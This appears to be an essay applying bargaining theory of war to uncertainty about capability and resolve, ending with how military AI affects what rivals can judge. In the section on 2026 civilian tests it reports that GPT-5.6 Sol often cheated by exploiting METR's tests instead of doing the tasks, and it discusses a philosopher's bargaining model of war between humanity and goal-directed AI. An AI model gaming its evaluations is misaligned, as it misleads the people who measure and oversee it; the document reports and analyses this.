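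The effect appears to be small and depends on an unusual kind of state. In one of their illustrations, the combined cost of war is 0.15, learning costs 0.05, and B's cost of war could be anything from −0.35 to 0.55. By their formulas, the risk of war then falls from about 71 to 67 per cent. A negative cost means that B gains from fighting apart from any prize it wins, as a leader might whose popularity rises in wartime. The effect arises only when the most determined types of B would gain more from the fighting itself than A would lose. The wars these types fight are not failures of bargaining, because no peaceful division would suit both sides.

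Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1 on average, that B already knows its type, and that A makes one offer. If costs cannot be negative, B's cost can range at most from 0 to 0.2, and with that range the risk of war is 25 per cent. If B's strength instead moves the odds by the same amount, from 0.4 to 0.6, A offers 0.5 and there is no war. But the range of possible strengths is not limited in this way. If the odds could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the risk is 50 per cent, and if they could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 67 per cent.

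Hidden capability is thus more dangerous than hidden costs in this model, mainly because uncertainty about strength can be much larger. A given amount of uncertainty about strength does no more harm than the same amount of uncertainty about costs. Other distributions of types would change the figures, but hidden costs would still be limited, because a state's cost cannot be negative and its average therefore limits how widely it can vary.

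### Knowing one's own stakes

In Gibilisco and colleagues' example, letting B learn its own costs raises the risk of war from zero to at least a quarter. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that two parties are more likely to end a confrontation peacefully when they know their own stakes better.

In this model of escalation, neither party makes offers. A party that concedes gets 1, its opponent gets 1 plus the value it places on prevailing, and both get 0 if a disaster happens first. Suppose prevailing could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each party, with all values equally likely. If neither knows more than this, both act as though it is worth 5, and the chance of peace is 0.286. If each privately knows its own value exactly, the chance is 0.533.

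A party that discovers it has little at stake gives up early, and one that discovers it has a lot at stake holds out longer. The confrontation ends as soon as either concedes, so the early concessions matter more and confrontations become shorter, even though the parties are no more cautious on average than before. Larger stakes make confrontations longer because both parties hold out longer.

The two models disagree partly because A can make B an offer in only one of them. In the bargaining model, A knows what an uninformed B expects from war and can offer exactly that, so B is certain to accept. If B learns more, A loses that certainty. In the other model, there is nothing to offer, so two equally uninformed parties have no such deal to lose, and they hold out against each other.

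If two parties are equally well informed, slightly improving one party's knowledge makes peace more likely, by half as much as improving both. But if they are unequally informed, slightly improving one party's knowledge can make peace less likely. In one example with stakes between 0 and 1, the chance of peace is 0.80 if neither party knows its own stakes and 0.87 if both do. It is over 0.999 if one party knows its stakes exactly and the other knows almost nothing about its own, because the uninformed party concedes almost at once.

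That near-certain peace depends on selecting one of the model's several equilibria. The assumption that each party has a tiny chance of being a type that never concedes is a standard way to select one, but not the only possible way.

These results concern resolve only. In the model, each party's stakes are independent of the other's, and the results don't cover facts that affect both sides, such as the odds of victory. The model therefore shows that better information about resolve can make peace more likely, but it doesn't show whether better information about capability would.

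### When both sides hide both things

In a real crisis, each side is usually unsure of both the other's capability and its resolve. Debs models this with a stronger state, A, that can make two offers, one before a first battle and one after it. Each state knows its own capability and resolve but not the other's. Debs assumes that what the weaker state would get from war depends more on capability than on resolve, and that the reverse is true for the stronger state.

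In the equilibrium he studies, events unfold as follows:

1. Every type of A makes the same harsh offer. B accepts it only if it is low in both capability and resolve.
2. If B refuses, they fight. The battle may be decisive, and the winner then takes everything in both rounds.
3. If both survive, an A with low resolve makes a generous offer, which any B accepts. An A with high resolve makes a tougher one, which only a B that is high in both capability and resolve refuses.

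A hopes that B is too weak to survive the first battle, so that A never has to make a concession. B hopes that it will survive and that A will then lack the resolve to continue. Both hopes can be reasonable at the same time, because neither state can tell which of its rival's qualities explains what the rival has done. Every type of A makes the same harsh offer, so B learns nothing from it about A's capability, and B may have refused the offer out of determination rather than strength.

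For example, suppose that both states are of the more capable type. In a decisive battle, A would beat a capable B with probability 0.7 and a less capable B with probability 0.9. If A thinks the two types are equally likely after the refusal, it puts its chance of winning at 0.8. B would beat a capable A with probability 0.3 and a less capable A with probability 0.4, so if it also thinks the two types are equally likely, it puts its chance at 0.35. The two estimates add up to 1.15, although neither state has reasoned badly. Blainey's overconfident rivals can thus appear in a model where both states are fully rational.

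Debs applies this to the Pacific War. By 1940, the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and American military capabilities were about four times as great. Japanese officials preparing for the Imperial Conference of 6 September 1941 thought it almost impossible to make the United States surrender. They hoped instead that early victories in the south, or a British surrender, might turn American opinion against the war. After its defeats at Midway and Guadalcanal, Japan changed its strategy but still aimed to inflict enough losses to make Washington seek terms. The plan to defend the home islands in 1945 had the same aim.

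The model fits the Japanese half of the case well. Tokyo had a good idea of American capability and hoped that American resolve would prove weak. The evidence for the American half is weaker. Debs relies on Roosevelt's wartime statements, such as his call for unconditional surrender at Casablanca in January 1943, and these cannot show what Washington expected when the talks with Japan failed in 1941. Other scholars explain Japan's decision by its fear of long-term economic decline, which is a commitment problem. Debs accepts much of that account and uses his own to explain how each side could still think it had a way to win.

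The model complicates any ranking of the two uncertainties. When only one side has a secret, a second round of bargaining makes hidden strength more dangerous but not hidden resolve. When both sides hide their strength and their resolve, doubt about B's strength tempts A to make a harsh offer, and doubt about A's resolve gives B a reason to refuse it. More reliable intelligence about B's forces might persuade A to offer better terms, but it would not correct B's hope that A will tire. The equilibrium holds only under particular conditions on the costs and odds, so Debs shows that rational states can fight such a war, not that they often do.

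## What past conflicts show about the two kinds of uncertainty

The models explain how hidden capability and hidden resolve can each lead to war, but not how often either has done so. This is difficult to learn from history because a government's private beliefs are hard to measure. So researchers need a visible effect that only one of the two kinds of uncertainty produces.

### Signs to look for

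Powell found that states learn about a rival's strength from battles, but not about its resolve. This suggests that the terms a state offers during a war can help show which of the two it is unsure of. If state A is unsure of state B's strength, A's terms should change when B fights better or worse than A expected. If A is unsure of B's resolve, its terms should change only because B keeps refusing them.

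This contrast is less clear in real wars. A state that loses half its army will probably offer more even if it has learned nothing. Powell's model leaves this out because each battle either ends the war or changes neither army. Terms can also stay fixed while a state is learning, as they do in Fearon and Jin's model when B does not trust A's promises. The unchanged demands Reiter found therefore do not rule out hidden strength.

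The other sign of which kind of uncertainty led to war is who wins. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.05 on average and that A makes a single offer. If B is hiding its strength, suppose three Bs in four are weak, and A would beat a weak B with probability 0.6 and a strong B with probability 0.4. A's average chance of winning a war is then 0.55 before the talks. But the weak Bs accept A's offer, so A fights only strong ones and wins 40 per cent of its wars. If B is hiding its resolve, suppose each side is equally likely to win. A fights only resolved Bs, who fight no better than the others, so A wins half its wars, the same as its chance before the talks.

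Fey and Ramsay find a related pattern under every bargaining procedure. If B hides its strength, and extra strength always improves its odds of winning, its weakest types never fight, its strongest types always do, and those in between fight some of the time (any of these groups may be empty). If B hides its costs, the risk of war never rises as those costs rise. They point out that researchers could test the prediction about costs without knowing how the states negotiated.

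Most European observers expected Russia to win the Russo-Japanese War, but Japan won, which is the pattern expected from hidden strength. One war cannot test a prediction about averages, though. That would take many wars, with the odds estimated beforehand by people who did not know either side's secrets. The test would also need to account for wars in which both sides were hiding their strength, because the two effects could cancel out.

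### The 1930s and 1973

Fey and Ramsay use Britain's doubts about Hitler as an example of uncertainty about resolve and the 1973 war as an example of uncertainty about capability, drawing on a 2009 work by Yarhi-Milo for both. Each case only partly fits the kind of uncertainty it is used to illustrate.

Not knowing how far Hitler would go could mean not knowing how much he would risk, which is resolve in the model's sense, or not knowing how much territory he wanted. Spaniel and Bils showed that, in a single negotiation, uncertainty about how much territory an opponent wants has the same effect as uncertainty about the odds of victory. Defeat would have been worse for Britain if Hitler wanted to dominate Europe than if he wanted only the German-speaking lands on his borders. Britain's own payoff from war therefore depended on his aims, which it did not know, so Fey and Ramsay's proof that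 some procedure can always keep the peace does not cover uncertainty about those aims.

The Munich agreement of 1938 might have satisfied Hitler if his aims had been limited. When he occupied Prague the following March, Britain learned without a war that his aims were wider. British planners also misjudged Germany's military capability by greatly overestimating how many people its bombing would kill, which probably made Britain more willing to concede.

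Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria were uncertain mostly about capability, as Fey and Ramsay say. The 1967 war had largely settled any question about Israel's willingness to fight, and Syria's leaders thought their military build-up had put them in a strong position to retake the Golan Heights. But the plan also depended on surprise, which was possible only because Israel misjudged whether its neighbours would attack. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, so it misjudged Egypt's willingness to fight because of a judgement about Egypt's capability.

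The 1967 war had also clearly shown Israel's strength. Six years later, its enemies still accepted what they had learned about its resolve but doubted that its army would do as well again. In this case at least, the lesson about capability went out of date sooner. The two cases cannot show which kind of uncertainty is more dangerous, because Fey and Ramsay chose them as illustrations and both ended in war.

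### Why correlations can mislead

Statistical studies avoid the problem of hand-picked cases by comparing many crises. Gibilisco and colleagues list six studies from 2003 to 2019, including Reed's and one by Kaplow and Gartzke, that test whether uncertainty or private information is associated with war. They also cite work by Uzonyi and Wells for the opposite prediction. Researchers cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they need a measurable proxy. Equality in strength is one possibility, because in Reed's model private information about strength matters more when rivals are nearly equal. But rivals that expect to fight may arm until they are equal, so a link between equality and war would not prove that uncertainty was the cause.

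Gibilisco and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that states choose how much to learn. In the earlier example, raising B's cost of learning its own strength from 0.004 to 0.024 made B less likely to learn it but nearly doubled the risk of war. Suppose a researcher cannot see what each B knows, only that governments try out their weapons more often when testing costs less. The researcher would find less war where there was more private information, and might conclude that private information prevents war. Yet war in this example requires private information, because only a B that has learned its strength ever refuses A's offer.

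If uncertainty is large compared with the losses from fighting, private information can prevent wars rather than cause them, because a state that has discovered it is weak will accept a low offer. So even if the bargaining model is right, the correlation between private information and war could be positive or negative.

The same problem affects other correlations. Suppose that private information makes war more likely, and that governments mostly seek such information when war would otherwise be unattractive. Wars could then be more common under conditions that discourage them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those conditions encourage war.

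### Cannons and the fall of Constantinople

One way around this problem is to study information that states did not choose to acquire. Denis Tchaouchev (2025) does this in a paper, also called *Learning When to Fight*, on how news of a famous siege affected warfare in fifteenth-century Europe.

Tchaouchev starts from the idea that new weapons spread faster than knowledge of how to use them. Each state has to judge a new weapon, and judgements may differ because testing is difficult and depends partly on luck. In the Second World War, for example, a shortage of scientists contributed to Germany's false conclusion that graphite would not work in a nuclear reactor. Armies may also develop different tactics for the same weapon. Before 1940 the French army seems to have known that German tank tactics were changing, but it used its own tanks to support infantry and expected German tanks to be slower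 than they were. A branch of the armed forces may also slant its reports to protect its budget. A government that believes such a report is misinformed, which is different from having private information in Fearon's sense. When an army uses the weapon in a war that others are watching, opinions should converge and states should find it easier to settle.

Europeans had used guns since at least 1326, but for about a century guns were no better than catapults. By the early 1440s, better gunpowder and longer barrels let guns break through castle walls, though many commanders had not noticed. In a survey of the period's manuals, only Christine de Pizan's treatise on fortification mentioned cannons. She wrote that taking a well-defended castle or city required 248 of them, roughly as many as the whole kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

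In 1453 the Ottomans took Constantinople after a 53-day siege. They used up to 70 cannons, which were no more advanced than those in western Europe. But they aimed several at the same point and fired almost without a break. Eyewitnesses stressed the power of these guns. After hearing the reports, the Duke of Burgundy expanded the artillery for a campaign he was planning.

Most sieges began with negotiations, and Tchaouchev argues that towns that knew what cannons could do were more likely to surrender without a fight. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers lined up their guns in full view and threatened to behead a member of the garrison for every shot that damaged the wall, starting with the commander. The defenders surrendered after the first volley. The besiegers used the guns to show their capability and the threat to convey their resolve.

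### What the siege data show

Places near Constantinople should have learned about the Ottoman guns first, and so should have had fewer sieges in the following years. To test this, Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, and counted how many took place each year in each Catholic diocese. He used medieval shipping costs to find the cheapest route from each diocese to Constantinople, and estimated from that how soon the diocese heard the news. He then compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses, a method known as difference-in-differences.

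The table gives the estimated fall in sieges for a diocese one standard deviation closer to Constantinople, a difference equal to the cost of about 2,400 kilometres of sea transport. The stricter model compares dioceses only with others in the same state and year, and controls for differences in towns, castles and trade routes.

| Model | Five years either side of 1453 | Ten years either side |
|---|---|---|
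| Simple | 53% | 50% |
| Stricter | 94% | 80% |

In the stricter model, 94 per cent amounts to about 0.9 fewer sieges per diocese over five years. This figure applies only to the 73 of Europe's 669 dioceses that had a siege in that period.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 94 per cent estimate runs from about a third to nearly all sieges. When Tchaouchev measures straight-line distance instead of transport cost, the stricter model implies that sieges nearly tripled for every extra 100 kilometres. Over 500 kilometres, that would be about a 160-fold difference, which is not plausible. The simple model finds no effect of straight-line distance in the first five years.

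The ten-year result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level. It loses significance under several of Tchaouchev's corrections for the fact that neighbouring dioceses often fought in the same wars. It also loses significance when he leaves out England, France and Scotland, where the end of the Hundred Years' War changed the pattern of fighting. The five-year result holds in both checks.

Timing is a bigger problem. The method assumes that without the news, sieges in near and distant dioceses would have followed the same trend. Tchaouchev estimates the effect of distance separately for each year, and these estimates average out as follows:

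| Period | Extra sieges for each additional 1,000 units of transport cost, compared with 1453 |
|---|---|
| 1443–47 | −3% |
| 1448–52 | +31% |
| 1454–58 | +87% |
| 1459–63 | +56% |

Tchaouchev sees no clear trend in the yearly estimates before 1453, since only the 1450 estimate is statistically significant. But the averages suggest that sieges were already shifting towards distant dioceses before Constantinople fell. On the logarithmic scale used in the model, the increase between the first two periods was almost as large as the increase after 1453.

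The news may also have travelled too fast to explain such a lasting difference. The first reports of the city's fall crossed Europe in about six months, and Greek refugees had reached England by 1455. But the largest yearly estimate is for 1457, and the effect was still clear in 1461. Detailed knowledge of Ottoman tactics may have spread more slowly than the refugees.

Some Europeans may have learned about cannons from wars nearer to them than the siege of Constantinople. The historian Clifford Rogers argues in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* that artillery overturned the defender's long-standing advantage in sieges during that war, which ended the year Constantinople fell. Tchaouchev checks whether the French campaigns in Normandy and Gascony between 1449 and 1453 had a similar effect on places nearby, and finds no sign that they did. But the places furthest from Constantinople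 tended to be close to Normandy, so if Europeans learned from both, the two effects would make each other somewhat harder to detect.

### Fewer sieges but not fewer wars

Using a separate list of wars, Tchaouchev finds that the number of wars did not fall in dioceses closer to Constantinople. He uses this to rule out the possibility that states there had stopped fighting each other in order to unite against the Ottomans. The finding also makes the study weaker evidence for bargaining theory, which predicts that agreement about capability will prevent wars.

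He suggests that defenders who knew their walls would not hold went out to meet the attackers in the field, where the slow, inaccurate guns were less useful. If so, the news from Constantinople may have changed where people fought rather than whether they fought. His data cannot settle this, because they leave out battles fought just outside a town's defences. The list of wars is also too coarse to show whether individual towns within a war surrendered more often.

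Sieges could have become rarer even if opinions about cannons had not converged. Besiegers usually did not know how much food and how many soldiers a town had, but Tchaouchev points out that this mattered much less once guns could break the walls in a day. In Fey and Ramsay's terms, victory depended less on hidden strength, so the cost threshold fell. On this explanation, cannons made peace easier because they gave attackers an overwhelming advantage, and a new weapon that left the two sides evenly matched would not have the same effect.

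According to Gibilisco and colleagues, the study shows that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict and that later demonstrations reduced it. They suggest it can be read as a test of their prediction that greater uncertainty about relative power makes war more likely. However, the data begin in 1443, more than a century after the first European guns, so they cannot show whether the arrival of cannons made sieges more common. The study offers some evidence that seeing a new weapon work reduces one kind of fighting, but it has no comparable test for resolve, so it cannot show whether learning about a rival's resolve would have reduced fighting more.

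## The case that AI mainly adds uncertainty about capability

Eyewitnesses at Constantinople could count the Ottoman guns and see the damage they did to the wall. An army that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) gives observers less evidence of its strength, so several scholars expect AI to make capability harder to judge. In the bargaining model, a state would then have to allow for a wider range of odds of winning a war when it decides what to offer a rival.

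AI works through other equipment and is not a weapon in itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares it to electricity. She lists four main military uses: analysing intelligence, supporting commanders' decisions, guiding weapons such as drones, and attacking or defending computer networks. In each case AI adds to something an army could already do, and a rival has to guess how much it adds.

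### What outsiders cannot count

Governments can count a rival's missile silos and tanks from satellite photographs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI has no such visible indicator. Progress lies mostly in data, private code and clusters of computers, and a state can copy code, hide it or disclose only part of it. The collection is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, but the point also applies to the software that armies use now.

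Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how much computing power it has. It is much harder to tell what programs it runs or how good they are, especially if the developer keeps its best models for itself. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says that China, for example, has models it does not make public, so the real gap between Chinese and American AI may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

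Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, add that military AI often looks like civilian AI. A warship used to need quarters for a crew, which helped observers recognise it. They imagine an uncrewed cargo ship, navigated by AI, that carries missile launchers but looks like any other cargo ship. They also note that armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and expect AI to cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

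Even when a weapon is easy to recognize as one, its software may matter most. The American company Lockheed Martin acknowledges that its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile uses AI. A rival that knows exactly how many of these missiles exist still does not know how reliably the software distinguishes a warship from a decoy.

Inspectors could answer some of these questions, but they would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Armed forces use AI in many areas, so an inspection could reveal weaknesses in all of them.

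They do not think military AI will inevitably be hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had chosen to protect the missiles from attack in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Governments could similarly run military AI on separate hardware, or require it to carry technical markers that civilian systems lack. This would help a rival to recognise military AI, though not to judge how well it works.

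A rival would also need to know how well an army uses its AI. Fearon, in another paper in the collection, imagines an AI system that designs an excellent drone swarm. The state would still have to build factories, and its armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, often while different branches disagreed. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, makes a similar point about gunpowder and aircraft. Both required large changes in military doctrine and industry. Some countries never managed these changes, and those that did were not always victorious in their wars.

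### Updates, opponents and demonstrations

A state needs years to build a new fleet, but it can improve the software across an existing one with a single update, so a rival's estimate of its capability can become outdated without any visible sign. In a paper on international security, OpenAI warns that nothing in governments' experience prepares them for a century's worth of progress in military science every decade. One of its examples is nuclear missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If one side quietly learned to find them, the military balance would change even though both fleets looked the same.

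The value of military AI also depends on what the enemy does. AI systems learn from past examples, but adversaries in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, according to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between routes of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI system, however intelligent, can know the route before the general gives the order.

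The enemy may also try to deceive the AI. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI could help deceivers more than it helps those trying to detect deception. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026) advise the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception. If both sides do this, each side's strength will depend partly on tricks the other has not yet seen.

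For similar reasons, AI's success in business may be a poor guide to how well it will work in war. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI works well because of the institutions around it, and that these may be missing in war. Companies can rely on contracts and courts, for instance, whereas armies face opponents trying to make their systems fail.

A state could try to remove a rival's doubts by demonstrating what its AI can do, but it would face the trade-off that Lindsey described between bargaining better and fighting better. Lindsay argues that this problem is serious for AI because so many plans for using it depend on speed, stealth and surprise. The clearest case is a hidden flaw in a rival's computer network. Suppose B's AI has found a flaw in A's network that would raise B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. If B proves this to A, A repairs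 the flaw and B's chance returns to 0.5, so B has no reason to expect better terms. By contrast, a missile keeps its range after a rival learns of it, although the rival can prepare for it.

Even a state that is willing to disclose its AI capabilities may struggle to convince others of them. Lonergan notes that engineers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output, and that even models whose makers call them open do not come with full information about their training data. A film of a successful drone attack shows only that the system worked at least once, in a place its owner chose.

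### Civilian tests in 2026

The best public evidence that AI is hard to measure comes from civilian and laboratory tests. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

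The result depended on how METR counted these attempts, as the figures reported by R&D World show:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, even though it had far better access than a rival government could expect. OpenAI gave it the model and the model's raw reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post, so a foreign government that relies on such reports sees only what the developer allows.

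Estimates of progress are also unstable. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one.

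AISI tested an early version of one of the two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

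Ten attempts with each version are too few for a firm comparison. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still have had at least six of the nine successes in twenty attempts about 18 per cent of the time. But there is other evidence that the newer version was better. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model, including the earlier version, had done, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

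Some observers argued that Mythos Preview was not noticeably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos sharing a name. Military intelligence agencies could similarly misjudge a rival's capability if they knew which system it used but not which version.

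These tests are weak evidence about war. AISI warned in April 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Nobody knows how to convert a time horizon or a number of completed attacks into a probability of victory. The tests show that capable evaluators with good access can disagree widely, but not how far governments misjudge each other's military AI.

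### Evidence from armed forces

There is less public evidence about military systems. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that armed forces already use AI for precision targeting in active conflicts, and for war games, logistics and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Medieval commanders who heard about a breach in a wall knew that guns had made it, but governments watching these conflicts may not be able to tell whether software or a human analyst found the target that a missile hit.

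Armed forces also seem to lack good measures of their own systems. According to a 2025 essay on the website The Republic of Agora, some programmes in the American defence department have excellent metrics, but these isolated figures cannot settle broader questions. The department asks for AI that is, among other things, reliable and traceable, but the essay argues that commanders would need much more precise predictions of its behaviour before they could rely on it for sensitive decisions.

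Researchers who study military AI are also cautious about its effects. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study meant to inform British policy, lists deep uncertainty about AI's impacts as one of its most important findings. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment of AI's effect on warfare preliminary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of national security practitioners, cites the American strategist Andrew Marshall's view that misjudging an adversary is less dangerous than misjudging how well your own institution can adapt.

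This evidence supports the claim that military AI is hard to judge. But much of it concerns governments and experts who are unsure about their own side's systems, and that uncertainty need not lead to war.

### Ignorance that both sides share

Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.6, depending on how well B's new AI works, and neither state has any idea which, so both put A's chance at 0.5. If each would lose 0.05 of the value of what they dispute by fighting, any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of it is better for both than war, so they can make a deal even if they are badly wrong about the AI.

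Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, confronts this problem directly. He is a philosopher who applies the bargaining model to a possible war between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He gives seven reasons why the winner of such a war would be hard to predict. Because he is not writing about states, each reason needs checking before it can support the argument about them:

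| Goldstein's reason | Does it apply to two states that use AI? | Who would be unsure? |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores do not translate into odds of victory | Yes | Both |
| Much of the fighting would be digital, with little track record | Partly, in attacks on networks | Both |
| Weapons that harm people may not harm machines | Hardly, since people would be on both sides | – |
| There has never been such a war | Partly, since rivals have fought before, but with other weapons | Both |
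| Designers cannot easily explain how AI reaches its goals | Yes | Both, including the owner |
| AI behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Both, though the owner may have seen some failures |
| AI decides much faster than people do | Partly, if both sides automate decisions | Both |

Nearly all the reasons that carry over would leave both states uncertain. Goldstein accepts that the two sides might find victory equally hard to predict and so agree about the odds, but he gives three reasons to doubt that they would agree.

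His first reason is that people and AI systems may analyse evidence with quite different tools. This reason applies less strongly to two human governments, but they could still disagree about what the same test means. A's analysts might count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, because nobody enforces a test's rules in war. B's might count it as failure, because a system that cheats in tests could also mislead its own commanders. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to very different estimates of capability. Harsanyi's principle rules out such disagreements, but it is particularly doubtful for a new technology.

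Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Many may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so that humanity would be certain to win a conflict with them. Governments are less likely to dismiss a rival state this way, but they may be too optimistic about their own AI. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps, notes that companies have strong incentives to promote AGI's potential to attract investors, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. The companies' claims could make one government too confident in its own systems and another too afraid of a rival's.

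Finally, he thinks that bluffing may have a larger effect when nobody can measure AI well. But in the bargaining model, a rational rival ignores claims that a weak state can make as easily as a strong one. The model supports the narrower point that a weak state has more to gain by passing for a strong one when its rival thinks its strength could lie anywhere in a wide range.

### When a secret test matters

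If neither side knows how capable one side's AI is, that side can gain private knowledge by testing it and keeping the result secret. Gibilisco and colleagues modelled a state that decides whether to spend resources to acquire such knowledge. How much a state learns depends on how accurate the test is.

In the example above, A's chance of winning is 0.4 if B's AI works well and 0.6 if it does not, and both are equally likely. War costs each side 0.05, and A makes a single offer. Now B tests its AI in secret. A knows that B has run the test and how accurate such tests are, but not the result.

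| How often the test is right | B's war payoff after a good result | B's war payoff after a bad result | What A keeps with a safe offer | A's average if it gambles | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – | 0% |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 50% |

A can safely offer B what B would expect from war after a good test result, or gamble by offering only what B would expect after a bad one. A does better by gambling if the test is right more than 75% of the time. Below that, A makes the safe offer, so B's private knowledge does not cause war, and B gets better terms than if it were uninformed, unless the test is useless. If war cost each side only 0.02, A would gamble once the test was right more than 60% of the time. If war cost each side 0.1, A would have no reason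 to gamble even if the test were perfect.

So the danger of a secret test depends on whether it predicts what would happen in combat. Many of the reasons AI is hard to measure also make secret tests less dangerous. If a system has only faced simulated networks without defenders, or has learned to cheat on its tests, its owner knows little more than a rival does about how it would perform in combat.

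Some uses of AI may be impossible to test. Fearon considers a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A huge number of things would have to go right, the situation would be unique, and no realistic trial is possible. AI might improve simulations of the strike, but it would be hard to tell whether the resulting forecasts were better or badly misleading. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable. The attacker would therefore know little that its rival does not, although the rival could still fear the strike.

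Two states learn less from tests about the balance between them if both use similar systems. The Belfer Center notes that foundation models, large general-purpose models that users can adapt, have made it easier for states with smaller economies to use military AI. If A and B adapted the same commercial model, B would also learn something about A's strengths from its own tests, and A could run many of the same tests. Each could still hide how well its forces use the model, which it may learn in private exercises.

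A secret that could decide a war may not affect a state's estimate of its own chances. Suppose B's drones can use either of two guidance methods, and A's defences can jam only one of them. B's chance of winning is 0.4 if A can jam the method B has chosen and 0.6 if it cannot. Each state knows its own choice and thinks the rival is equally likely to have made either one, so both put the odds at even and would accept an even split. If B's spies discover which method A can jam, B can choose the other and know that its chance is 0.6. A cannot tell whether the spies succeeded, so B now has private knowledge of its own chances, which can lead to war.

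The argument therefore seems strongest for attacks on computer networks. If B has found a flaw in A's network that A does not know about, B may be able to test it on a copy of the same software, but B cannot reveal the flaw without losing the use of it. Unreleased models are similar, since their owners can test them against many kinds of defence. The argument is weaker for weapons that no one has been able to test in realistic conditions. In all these cases the private knowledge may not last, because A may update its software before B can use it.

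### What rivals can still see

AI development also leaves visible traces, and AI may help states to interpret them. Kreps notes that governments can track published test results, the amount of computing a developer uses and the energy its data centres consume. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep leading AI development and to publicise their breakthroughs for commercial reasons, though they warn that states could hide military work behind this activity. Spies inside a leading project could learn much more. Lonergan adds that AI could help states to draw better conclusions about a rival's capabilities and intentions from large amounts of data, if the algorithms are reliable and the data are not too biased. Kreps suggests that AGI could also simulate a crisis to help rivals anticipate how each would interpret the other's actions. These are good reasons to doubt that AI makes every part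 of capability harder to judge. A government can probably estimate how much computing a rival has and roughly how good its best public models are, which limits how far wrong it can be. It will be harder to learn how well the rival's forces use those models, or which flaws the rival has found in the government's networks.

Lindsay expects AI to change the costs of war as well as what states know about each other's strength. He expects the change in costs to affect the evidence that states have about each other's willingness to fight.

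## The case that AI also makes resolve harder to read

A state that sends soldiers into danger shows that it is prepared to lose some of them, and a rival learns less if the state sends machines instead. Some scholars therefore expect AI to make resolve, as well as capability, harder to judge, while others think lower costs of war make threats easier to believe. AI could leave a rival unsure what a war would cost the state, what its leaders intend, or whether they control their forces. In the bargaining model, resolve means a low cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so only the first of these doubts is strictly about resolve.

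### What a rival learns from uncrewed forces

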